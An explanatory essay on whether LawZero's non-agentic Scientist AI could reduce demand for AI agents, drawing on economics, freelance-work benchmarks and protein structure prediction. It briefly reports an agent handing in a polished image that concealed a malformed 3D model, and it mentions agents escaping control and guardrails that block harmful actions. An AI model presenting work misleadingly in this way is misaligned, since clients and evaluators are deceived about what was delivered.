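# What capability level a non-agentic scientist AI needs to displace demand for agentic systems

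## What a scientist AI is, and two meanings of capable enough

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions over many steps to reach a goal. Asked to fix a bug in a program, for example, it plans the steps, carries them out with the tools it has, checks the results and continues until the job is done. A scientist AI produces explanations and assigns probabilities to statements, but leaves any action to someone else. The best-known version is the Scientist AI of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he launched in June 2025. At its launch, LawZero (2025) called the design a practical and effective alternative to "today's uncontrolled agentic AI systems". In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026).

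Calling a scientist AI an "alternative" to agents implies that people who would otherwise build or buy agents could choose it instead. Whether they would depends on whether it is capable enough. It might have to equal the best general models, or it might only have to be good enough for certain scientific and advisory uses. A system that meets only the second standard would cost far less to build.

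### The design

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a system with two parts. A world model takes a set of observations and proposes theories that would explain them, written as causes and effects in ordinary or formal language. It does not settle on one theory. Each gets a weight, which depends on how probable the theory makes the observations and on how short the theory is. Length counts exponentially: ten extra bits of description cut a theory's starting weight by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. In principle it does so by averaging over all the theories:

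P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(Y | X, theory)

Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, but one gives a new drug a 90% chance of damaging the liver and the other gives it 10%. The system should answer 50%. An ordinary neural network might have learned only one of the theories, and would then answer 90% or 10% with no sign that the other theory fit just as well.

There are far too many possible theories to compute that sum exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to the game of Go, where the rules fit on a page but strong play takes a large network. The world model can generate as many practice examples for the network as the available computing power allows. They expect this to reduce the need for real-world data and to leave computing power as the only limit on the network's improvement. That is attractive for safety,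 but less so for anyone whose budget is too small to buy much computing power. They also concede that researchers have so far tried these methods only on theories from single domains, using networks much smaller than those at the frontier (the best general capability that any developer has reached at a given date).

Each query runs on a fresh copy of the system, with no memory of earlier queries, and repeating a query gives the same answer. An agent needs a lasting record of its goal and progress, which this design leaves out. A user could restore that record by feeding the answers and new observations of the world into the next query, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the result would be an agent.

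The parts now have different names. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the latest formal account, calls the central component the Predictor. An Explainer proposes intermediate statements, like the lines of a proof sketch, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to them on the way to its answer. A layer of explicit code around both, called the scaffold, releases or withholds the answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. This is the probability of rain that day, whereas a language model computes the probabilities of the next words in a text.

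Two changes to training are meant to bring this about. First, LawZero plans to rewrite the training text so that most of it becomes a record of who said what, where and when. Only direct measurements, program outputs, proved theorems and the like enter as facts. A thousand web pages claiming that the Earth is flat then serve as evidence about the people who wrote them. Second, no training signal may depend on the effects a prediction has once someone has read it. LawZero calls this consequence invariance, and it is intended to remove any incentive for the system to slant its answers to influence events.

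The 2026 paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous Predictor. It lists requirements for rewriting the data but gives no finished algorithm. The safety proof also does not show that the Predictor would predict well, and the paper relies on a separate set of assumptions for competitive performance. Customers will look at performance first, though a safety regulator might start with the proof.

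### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, contrasts a weighing scale, which can only display a weight, with a language model with internet access, which can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness means favouring one outcome over another. A chess engine is goal-directed because it is designed to favour winning over losing, whereas a simulation of the planets' orbits favours no outcome.

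On this account an AI system needs all three pillars to pose a serious risk of escaping human control, so taking away any one of them would deal with most of the danger. The Scientist AI design takes away goal-directedness altogether and cuts affordances down to the output of a probability, with the second cut serving as insurance in case the first fails. It keeps intelligence, as much of it as the builders can get. (Other designers go the opposite way and restrict intelligence. A self-driving car is an agent, but it knows about little besides driving.)

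The trouble, commercially, is that many buyers are paying for the affordances. Somebody who wants two hundred invoices sent out does not want a well-calibrated probability that sending them would be a good idea. Bengio and colleagues think that intelligence without the other two pillars is still worth a great deal, and they list three intended uses:

1. as a tool that helps human scientists to make discoveries faster, in medicine for example;
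2. as a guardrail, which estimates the harm that another AI's proposed action would do and blocks the action above a set threshold;
3. as a research tool for working out how to build superintelligent AI safely, if that can be done at all.

In scientific research and in AI research, the Scientist AI would be what economists call a substitute for agents, because it would do work that a laboratory might otherwise give to one. A guardrail is a complement, a product that raises demand for another. Only people who use agents need a guardrail, and a good one makes agents safer to buy.

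*Safety from Honesty* notes that its guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor as part of an agent. When Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero, he named safe agents as a later aim in *Introducing LawZero*. By April 2026 he had told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that an agentic Scientist AI was the next step after the guardrail, and he granted that the world is demanding agents. Such a system might be very good to have, but if it took over the market, safer agents would have replaced more dangerous ones and the demand for agents would be as strong as before. An agentic Scientist AI therefore has to count as an agent here, and the displacement question concerns only the non-agentic version.

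### The cheap-entry argument

Why would anyone expect a nonprofit to build a system that matters commercially, when the leading companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars between them? Bengio supplied most of an answer in the same interview. With the general fall in the cost of AI added, it makes the following argument:

1. The Scientist AI can use the same network architectures, training methods and raw text as today's language models. Only the training objective and the preparation of the data differ.
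2. Improvements that other developers pay for therefore carry over to it, and gains in efficiency make any given level of capability cheaper each year.
3. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt, provide a ready-made starting point. Adapting one by further training, known as fine-tuning, costs far less than training from scratch.
4. So a modest budget can build a competitive scientist AI.
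5. Buyers and developers who can have a competitive system without an agent's dangers will take it, and the demand for agents will fall.

The claim about shared methods is reasonable, but Bengio goes further. He expects a Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model of the same size, because it would reason in a more structured way and because knowledge of causes carries over better to new situations. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, objected that companies would surely be investing in the idea if that were true. Bengio replied that they are too absorbed in competing with one another to consider a different approach, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. Both explanations could be right, but only a comparison between trained models of equal size will settle whether a Scientist AI is more capable. LawZero plans to make that comparison.

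Bengio says the mathematical guarantee applies only to a system trained from scratch. Fine-tuning an open model might well make it more honest, but that would be an experimental finding with no theorem behind it. A system with the guarantee could be a small model, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, which Bengio says "won't be competitive", or a full-scale model, which he thinks would cost billions of dollars to train. At least for now, then, the argument combines the low cost of fine-tuning with a guarantee that fine-tuned models don't have.

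Open-weight models, the ready-made starting point, may also be worse than they look. Bengio's team found that most of them score lower on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio takes this as a sign that their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests.

The larger problem is the word "competitive", which can mean two things.

"Capable enough" can mean *frontier parity*: matching the best general models across most tasks. In this sense, the conclusion does not follow, because cheaper training also helps the leading companies, which have more money to spend on it. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fourfold every year, a nonprofit with one sixty-fourth of a leading company's budget will reach each level three years after the company does (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). This capability lag, the time by which a system trails the frontier, will stay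 at three years as long as the ratio of budgets holds. The lag is shorter for a builder who starts from an open model, because somebody else has already paid for most of the training, but it disappears only if the open models are themselves at the frontier. Wiblin reports a similar objection from critics of the Scientist AI: frontier capabilities are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

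"Competitive" can also mean *task sufficiency*, which is being good enough for one use that buyers need nothing better. This standard is fixed, so falling costs eventually make it reachable. The critics' objection is then much weaker, because being three years behind matters little in a use where the models of three years ago were already adequate. But the argument's conclusion also becomes narrower. A system that is sufficient for one use can reduce demand for agents in that use, and there is no reason to expect it to reduce demand elsewhere.

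The cheap-entry argument sounds convincing because the two meanings are easy to confuse. It shows that a sufficient system is affordable, then draws a conclusion that would follow from parity. The 2025 paper uses both standards, for different purposes. For scientific research, Bengio and colleagues write that networks specialised in a single domain "might be sufficient (for now)". For guardrails, they require a system at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, which is close to parity when the guarded AI is a frontier agent.

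### Displacement by choice and by rule

The argument's last step also assumes displacement by choice, meaning that buyers and developers are free to choose and that they choose the scientist AI while agents are still on sale. Bengio supports this assumption by arguing that companies now take risks because they know of no way to be both safe and competitive, and that most of them would adopt a method that offered both. Wiblin added "Depending on the cost", and Bengio agreed. But Bengio was speaking of his whole programme, which includes safe agents, so a company could accept his argument and still sell agents.

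In displacement by rule, governments restrict agents through a law or an international agreement, and the scientist AI supplies enough of the lost benefit to make the restriction acceptable. Bengio and colleagues sketched this route in 2025, suggesting that if people can get *many* of the benefits of AI safely, countries may find it easier to agree on rules against the most acute risks. Bengio made the same point to 80,000 Hours and added that regulation would still be necessary even if a safe method were available, because some developers would ignore that method.

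The two routes require different levels of capability. If buyers are free to choose, a scientist AI has to leave them better off than a competing agent would. If a law bans or restricts agents, the scientist AI has to be good enough that voters and governments will accept its shortfall compared with unrestricted agents. Providing "many of the benefits" is a much easier standard than being "as good as the alternative", but meeting only that standard doesn't help until the law passes.

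### A buyer's condition

A little arithmetic makes the choice route more precise. The condition below is this reference's own, and the numbers are illustrative. Take a buyer with one task to get done, and let

- v be the value of the task to the buyer if it succeeds;
- qA and qS be the success rates of the agent and of the scientist AI (for the latter, the rate at which the task succeeds when people follow its advice);
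- cA and cS be their prices;
- r be the buyer's expected loss from the agent's misbehaviour, such as deleted files or leaked data;
- h be the cost of the human labour needed to act on the advice.

The agent is worth v·qA − cA − r to the buyer, and the scientist AI is worth v·qS − cS − h. The buyer does better with the scientist AI when

qS > qA − (cA + r − cS − h) / v

Suppose the task is worth $1,000. The agent succeeds 80% of the time and costs $20, and the scientist AI costs $10. The rest of the comparison depends on how much labour remains after the scientist AI gives its advice and how much damage the agent might do.

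| Situation | h | r | Success rate the scientist AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People must carry out the advice, and the agent is fairly safe | $200 | $30 | 0.96 |
| People do the physical work whichever system the buyer picks | $0 | $30 | 0.76 |
| People must carry out the advice, and the agent is risky | $200 | $300 | 0.69 |

In the top row, the scientist AI has to be right 96% of the time to compete with an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, because it leaves $200 of work undone that the agent would do. In the middle row, the agent no longer has that advantage. For example, a chemist may have to run a reaction by hand whichever system suggested it. The scientist AI can then be slightly worse than the agent and still be the better purchase. In the bottom row, the scientist AI again leaves work undone that the agent would do, but the agent's expected damage outweighs the labour it saves.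 The capability a scientist AI needs therefore depends on the task, and can be well above or well below the agent's.

For some tasks, even a perfect scientist AI would not displace demand for agents. With the top row's other numbers unchanged, the required success rate reaches 1.00 when the leftover labour costs $240. Above that cost, the buyer does better with an agent that fails one time in five than with an adviser that is never wrong. Better agents also raise the required rate. If the agent's success rate rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the top row's requirement rises from 0.96 to 1.06, which is impossible. Safer agents raise it too, which is awkward for LawZero because its guardrail is meant to make agents safer. A guardrail that cut the expected damage from $300 to $30 at no extra charge would move the buyer from the bottom row to the top one.

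The required rate also depends on the size of the task. If v were $10,000 and everything else in the top row stayed the same, the required rate would be 0.816, barely above the agent's own 0.80. When the stakes are large compared with prices, labour and expected damage, the buyer wants whichever system succeeds more often, so the scientist AI has to roughly match the agent, though only on that task.

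The condition is crude because it treats bad advice as worthless, when it may be harmful, and counts only the buyer's losses. It therefore leaves out damage an agent does to other people's property, unless a court makes the buyer pay for it.

Those losses to other people could justify banning the agent. Under a ban, the buyer in the top row would compare the scientist AI with leaving the task undone, and would want the scientist AI at any success rate above 0.21, which is ($10 + $200) / $1,000. If both systems succeed 80% of the time, the agent is worth $750 to the buyer and the scientist AI is worth $590, so the ban still costs the buyer $160 a task. If the scientist AI harms no one else, the ban has a net benefit on this task only if the agent would have done more than $160 of expected damage to other people.

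## Freelance and office work, where buyers want the task done

Freelance and office work is about the least promising market for a scientist AI, because the buyer usually wants a finished product, such as an animation, a floor plan or a correct spreadsheet. Advice leaves most of the work still to be done. Under the buyer's condition, that remaining labour raises the success rate an adviser needs, sometimes above 100%. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that the problem is general, and expects systems that act to beat systems that only inform in almost every market and to become more intelligent as well.

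### Gwern's argument

Gwern was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had pointed out that most software calculates which option scores best and then displays the result. Google Maps, for example, ranks the routes, and the driver picks one. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the top-scoring option itself. Karnofsky thought that very advanced AI could also display its results without acting on them, and would be far safer if it did. Gwern calls such a system a Tool AI. Bengio's Scientist AI is a stricter version that returns probabilities and recommends nothing.

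The economic half of Gwern's essay starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to that step's share of the total time. If people account for a share s of the time, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/s. Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading program whose human supervisor causes half the delay in each decision. However good the program gets, the firm can't trade more than twice as fast as it does now, which would put it at a severe disadvantage against a rival with no supervisor.

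It is hard to win this market with a more capable adviser. As the adviser improves, the person who carries out its advice accounts for a growing share of the remaining time and cost, so buyers gain more by removing that person from the process.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play each other with computer help. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters could win by choosing among moves several programs suggested. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly help by preparing openings. Human help may stay useful for longer in ordinary work, such as designing a bathroom to a client's brief, because such work lacks the fixed rules and undisputed winner of chess.

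The essay also gives a commercial example. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It then switched to a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The new system took account of how each recommendation would affect what the viewer did later, and one of its developers called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. LawZero's training rule, consequence invariance, may well be a wise restriction, but it excludes this kind of improvement.

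Gwern also argues that drivers use Google Maps because they want to arrive, preferably without driving. He therefore expects buyers to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". He grants that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain.

A buyer who wants only answers might seem safe from all this. According to the intelligence half of the essay, however, a system that can choose what to compute and what to learn from will also give better answers. Gwern finds such choices at every level:

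- While it answers a question, a neural network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing and what to look up.
- During training, it can choose which examples to study next and how large a correction to make after each.
- Before training, an automated search can choose the network's settings and even its architecture.
- Out in the world, a system can choose which new data to collect and which experiments to run.

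Choosing each test based on the last result can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree, and each test shows only whether the material melts at a given temperature. The system needs on the order of a thousand tests if it picks temperatures at random, but only ten if it uses each result to halve the remaining range, because 2^10 is 1,024. In general, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error as a fraction of the range.

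AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, shows the same effect on a larger scale. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which brought it to the level of a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that no human record contained. Experts also avoid stupid moves, so a program that has learned only from their games may respond absurdly when somebody plays one.

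Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act, and it is then a Tool AI. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting does not help. But the proof compares ideal systems and leaves out price and risk. An agent on sale today may act when it shouldn't, and the buyer bears the consequences. Gwern says that systems with more freedom of choice are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

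Most of the intelligence half also depends on a very broad sense of "action". Today's language models routinely choose which parts of the input to concentrate on, and nobody calls them agents for that. A scientist AI could use nearly everything on Gwern's list without pursuing any goal in the world. The exception is the last item, because a scientist AI cannot collect new data itself, so someone has to run the search or the experiment for it. This is a serious handicap in a laboratory, but a smaller one when judging whether a contract clause would stand up in court.

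### Barak's reply

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, disputes the intelligence half on different grounds. He observes that a model's intelligence grows with the computing power used to train it. The most efficient way to use that power is to predict existing text, because the right answer to every exercise is available at once. A system that had to act and wait for a reward could never get through trillions of training steps. Barak estimates that 99.9% of the computation behind a chatbot like GPT-3.5 went into the predictor, which he calls an "intelligence forklift". A light adapter on top turns the predictor into a chatbot or a stock-trading agent. In his view, large static predictors supply most of the intelligence and agents put it to use.

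The 99.9% figure fits models from 2022. Developers have since used far more reinforcement learning, so the figure is lower now, though models still get most of their general knowledge from prediction.

Barak's concessions matter more to the displacement question than his claim does. He accepts that people will build agents and find them useful. He does not argue that humans must always stay in the loop, and he expressly does not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. If he is right, a scientist AI can be as intelligent as an agent, and the economic argument in Gwern's essay still holds. That argument may even be stronger, because if the adapter costs a thousandth as much to build as the predictor, anyone who owns an excellent predictor can get an excellent agent for little more.

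### The Remote Labor Index

The economic half can be tested. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried AI agents on 240 freelance projects, most of them real commissions. They started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. They recruited 358 freelancers, bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, and added some projects from elsewhere. After they removed unsuitable ones, the index covered 23 categories, including video, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis.

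Each project consists of a brief, the client's input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects are very large. The longest took 450 hours and the most expensive cost $22,500.

An agent receives the brief, the files and an instruction not to ask questions. For each project, three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work commissioned. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which they find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

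In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, successfully completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Manus's six were cheap projects, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Many of the failures were crude. Agents handed in corrupted files, houses that changed shape from one picture to the next, and an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes.

The best agent's rate rose more than sixteenfold in the 13 months to November 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, and both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

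Better models explain part of the rise, but the July tests also gave agents more room to act. Each agent had a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A separate critic agent opened the finished files, inspected them as a demanding client would, and sent the work back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that this loop of checking and revising improved the agents' work, which fits Gwern's argument. It is unclear how much of the rise came from the loop, because the models changed at the same time.

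Even at 41.3%, a professional would still have to do more than half of the projects. Results for office work are similarly mixed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. So buyers still have good reason to want something better, and the question is whether an adviser could provide it instead of a better agent.

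### How much of the work is advice

We can use the briefs in the index to ask what a very good scientist AI could contribute to each project. The first two columns below come from Mazeika and colleagues, and the third is a judgement about what is left when only the client or a freelancer can act.

| Project | What the client asked for | What an adviser could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Earbuds | Five short 3D animations, plus the 3D models | Which features would interest buyers most |
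| Apartment | Three illustrated bathroom designs, six furniture layouts, and plans for lighting, electrics and floors | Which layout would suit the rooms best |
| "Mega Merge" | A web game of under 5 MB, with physics, music and sound effects | Whether players would enjoy the rules |
| World Happiness dashboard | An interactive map linked to a second chart | Why some countries score higher than others |
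| Halloween advertisements | Two images showing recipes and a discount code | Which design would sell more |

Advice alone would complete none of these tasks. The apartment brief requires the designer to choose a final layout from six, but the rest is a long list of drawings. The happiness dashboard comes closest, because it is meant to help visitors explore why some countries are happier than others, and a scientist AI might answer that question better than any chart. But the client was paying for a web page that other people could use.

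Some non-agentic systems can produce more than advice. A language model can write the code for a simple dashboard in a single answer, and an image generator can draw an advertisement. Many of the agents' few successes in 2025 were similar, including logos, sound effects, written reports and code for interactive charts. Bengio's design cannot produce any of these because it outputs only probabilities. Buyers might use a less restricted scientist AI, one that wrote files on request, for some of these jobs. But it would compete with agents whose average attempt already cost only $2.34 to generate in 2025.

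The index understates how much paid work consists of advice. Mazeika and colleagues left out coaching and tutoring because they require conversation with the client, most legal work because of private information, and content writing because AI could already do much of it. A contract opinion or a market analysis is much closer to what a scientist AI produces than an animation is. But agents also do well at this kind of work. In September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on the leaderboard of *APEX Benchmarks*, from Mercor, a company that builds such tests with the help of professionals. The tasks come from investment banking, corporate law and consulting, would take a professional several hours, and involve working in documents and spreadsheets as well as reaching a judgement. A scientist AI that offered only the judgement would have to be clearly better at it than agents that also write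 the document.

A scientist AI seems better suited to checking finished work than to doing it, but checking can also require operating software. In the July tests, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that a client could easily have paid for. It had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was a malformed block. Exposing this meant opening the 3D project and looking at the shapes. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, but it could not reliably operate the software, and it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. A scientist AI could not operate the software at all, so someone would have to extract the evidence first. Anyone who did buy one to check work would be using it alongside an agent.

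### A ceiling on what advice can save

The adviser's best chance is to make the freelancer faster. Take the average project, at $633, and a client who lets an agent try first and hires the freelancer only if the result is unusable. Suppose the attempt costs $150, which is the spending cap that the Center for AI Safety set for Fable 5, and checking the result takes $10 of the client's time. With a success rate of 41.3%, the client saves on average

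0.413 × $633 − $160 ≈ $101

per project. An adviser that costs $10 matches this if it cuts the freelancer's bill by $111, or about 18%. (The calculation applies one success rate to projects of every size. That is reasonable for recent models, since the Center for AI Safety found that their success does not fall as the human hours rise.)

A good adviser might cut the freelancer's bill by 18%, at least on projects where the freelancer spends a lot of time deciding what to make. So the economic half of Gwern's argument is not yet decisive at today's success rates and a price of $150 an attempt. But to keep up with an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the adviser would have to cut the bill by 56%, and at a 95% success rate, by 71%. Agents are also likely to get cheaper, which would raise those figures further.

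The adviser can save only the hours spent making decisions and correcting bad ones. If those hours make up 30% of a project, even a perfect adviser saves only 30%, because somebody still has to model the earbuds and animate them. This limit depends on the type of work, so a smarter adviser doesn't raise it. On many projects, agents will save more time than this limit allows before they become reliable.

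The client can also use both systems. When the agent fails, the freelancer who takes over can consult the scientist AI. This adds demand for the scientist AI without displacing the agent.

### What people are buying

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe the demand for agents as derived demand, meaning that people want the result and buy the agent to get it. They expect people to use agents when an agent would make a better decision than they would, or when it would decide about as well, or even a little worse, with far less effort from them. A more accurate scientist AI could compete for the people who want better decisions, but the added accuracy would not attract those who want to save effort.

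Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to take on tasks that people would otherwise never attempt, such as collecting dozens of quotes for a repair and booking the best one. An adviser can tell a householder that thirty quotes would be better than three, but the householder then has more work to do collecting them.

Consumer products have moved in this direction. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and in December opened them to $20-a-month subscribers, as Fortune reported. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta sells a similar product called Muse.

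The most promising demand for a scientist AI comes from people who want answers to questions. Chatterji and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), sorted messages by purpose. About half were requests for information or advice, and about 40% were requests to produce something, such as a draft or a program. Most work-related messages were requests to produce something. The data end in mid-2025, before Dots and Muse existed, so delegation probably makes up a larger share of AI use today.

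Half of all messages is a large market, and task sufficiency is a realistic standard in much of it, since many everyday questions do not need the best model. But the people sending those messages were already using a chatbot, so a scientist AI that answered them better would take customers from chatbots without changing the demand for agents.

A scientist AI could displace agents where buyers want a question answered. Google's Deep Research, which Shahidi and colleagues call perhaps the prototypical AI agent, searches the web, evaluates what it finds, searches again and writes a report. A scientist AI could compete with it if an ordinary search program supplied the documents, and buyers who care about honest probabilities might prefer it. Deep Research would still have the advantage Gwern describes, because it can use the results of each search to choose the next. Whether better judgement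 makes up for a worse choice of documents would depend on the question, and nobody has yet compared the two using a trained Scientist AI.

No level of non-agentic capability wins the market for finished work while agents are allowed. Neither frontier parity nor perfect accuracy would be enough, because the client is paying mainly for work that comes after the answer. The exceptions are buyers for whom an agent's mistakes would cost more than its labour saves. This would change in what RAND, an American research institute, calls a Tool World, where AI only assists people. The client with the $633 project would then have to hire the freelancer anyway, and a $10 adviser would be worth buying if it cut the bill by 2%.

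## Protein structure prediction, where a specialised model was enough

A biologist who wants to know the shape of a protein can get everything she needs from a system that only answers questions. Protein structure prediction is therefore a far better market for a scientist AI than freelance work. Bengio and colleagues call it the best-known example of narrow AI advancing a science and cite it as evidence that such progress doesn't require agents. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for the task, doesn't pursue goals in the world, and two of its creators shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

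### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard types. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids from DNA is cheap, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the cost at $100,000 or more per protein. Laboratories have found the shapes of fewer than 0.1% of known proteins.

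AlphaFold takes in the protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. The related sequences provide evidence about the protein's shape. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other as the protein evolves. Positions that change together across many species are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

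AlphaFold outputs coordinates for every atom except hydrogen, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) compared confidence with true accuracy on 10,795 protein chains. A confidence of 90 corresponded to an average accuracy of about 89. Biologists can use the score to see which parts of the prediction to distrust, so it serves a similar purpose to the output of Bengio's design, although that design would return the probability that a statement is true.

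### The blind contest

Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction programs every two years in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Laboratories that have solved a protein's structure but not yet published it give the organisers the sequence, so competitors can't look up the answer. The competing groups typically have three weeks to send in their predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, and independent assessors then compare these with the experimental result.

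The main score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the experimental one, calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place, and average the four percentages. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) A prediction with 70% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 90% within 2 and all within 4 would score (70 + 90 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 90. The assessors had long regarded a score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy.

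Through 2016, the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said that the problem was "in some sense" solved, though he was speaking of single proteins, a restriction that has turned out to be important.

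### A ceiling on quality

Scores for single proteins have barely moved since. The contest's organisers explain in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) that predictions for most proteins already agree with experiments about as well as experimental uncertainty allows.

Suppose, for example, that the experimental structure is off by 0.8 ångströms and the prediction by 0.6, and that the two errors are independent. The measured disagreement is then √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0 ångström. A rival program that halves the prediction error to 0.3 lowers the disagreement only to about 0.85, and even a perfect program would leave it at 0.8. Above some level of quality, buyers can hardly detect an improvement, and many would have no use for it.

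A cheap model that reaches such a ceiling can stay in demand for years. ColabFold, a server that runs AlphaFold 2, had the same median score for single proteins in the 2024 contest as the newly released AlphaFold 3, although AlphaFold 2's code had been public since 2021. AlphaFold 3 failed less often and scored more than ten points higher on seven targets. A laboratory with a difficult protein therefore had reason to prefer it, but for a typical protein the three-year-old model worked just as well.

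By August 2026, Google DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that Moult was not surprised, because the company had done what it set out to do. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* still offers more than 260 million predicted structures for free. Anyone with a better predictor of single proteins, including LawZero, would have to compete with a free product that most users find good enough.

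### Where better predictions are still worth having

The 2024 contest also covered harder tasks, and most of its results were well below the ceiling. The figures below for complexes come from *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), and the rest come from Kryshtafovych and colleagues.

| Task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Shape of a single protein | At the experimental limit for most proteins |
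| Shape of several proteins joined together | Leading groups got slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy |
| Position of a drug-like molecule on a protein | About half of AlphaFold 3's predictions were within 1 ångström |
| Strength of the molecule's binding | Rank correlation with experiment of 0.42 |
| Alternative shapes of a molecule that moves | High accuracy on previously unseen shapes for one target in ten |
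| Shape of RNA with no known relative | Almost all predictions were poor |

The figure for binding strength is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that a method ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. If there are no ties, a value of 0.42 means that the method ranks about 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That would be useful to a chemist deciding which of two compounds to make, but the chemist would still need to run the experiment. The organisers then gave the groups the experimental structures and asked them to rank the compounds again. The rankings did not improve, so errors in the predicted structures were evidently not what limited them.

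Open models have since made progress on several of these tasks. Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) released Boltz-2, which predicts binding strength nearly as well as the slow physical simulations that drug companies use, with a small fraction of the computation. ESMFold2 predicts the structures of joined proteins, including antibodies attached to their targets, better than AlphaFold 3 does, as Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*. Its developers at Biohub, a research institute in California, used it to design new antibodies, and a high proportion worked in the laboratory. OpenBind-0, a fully open model of proteins with small molecules attached, came with 717 new experimental structures for testing such models, as Colbert (2026) reports in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*.

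*我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places at the 2026 contest in Rome. The team's system runs several prediction engines and selects the best candidate. That approach makes sense when different programs fail on different targets, as they did with drug-like molecules in 2024. But a first place only shows that a system did better than the other entries, and Moult said in August 2026 that predicting how a protein changes shape and how molecules bind to it was not fully solved.

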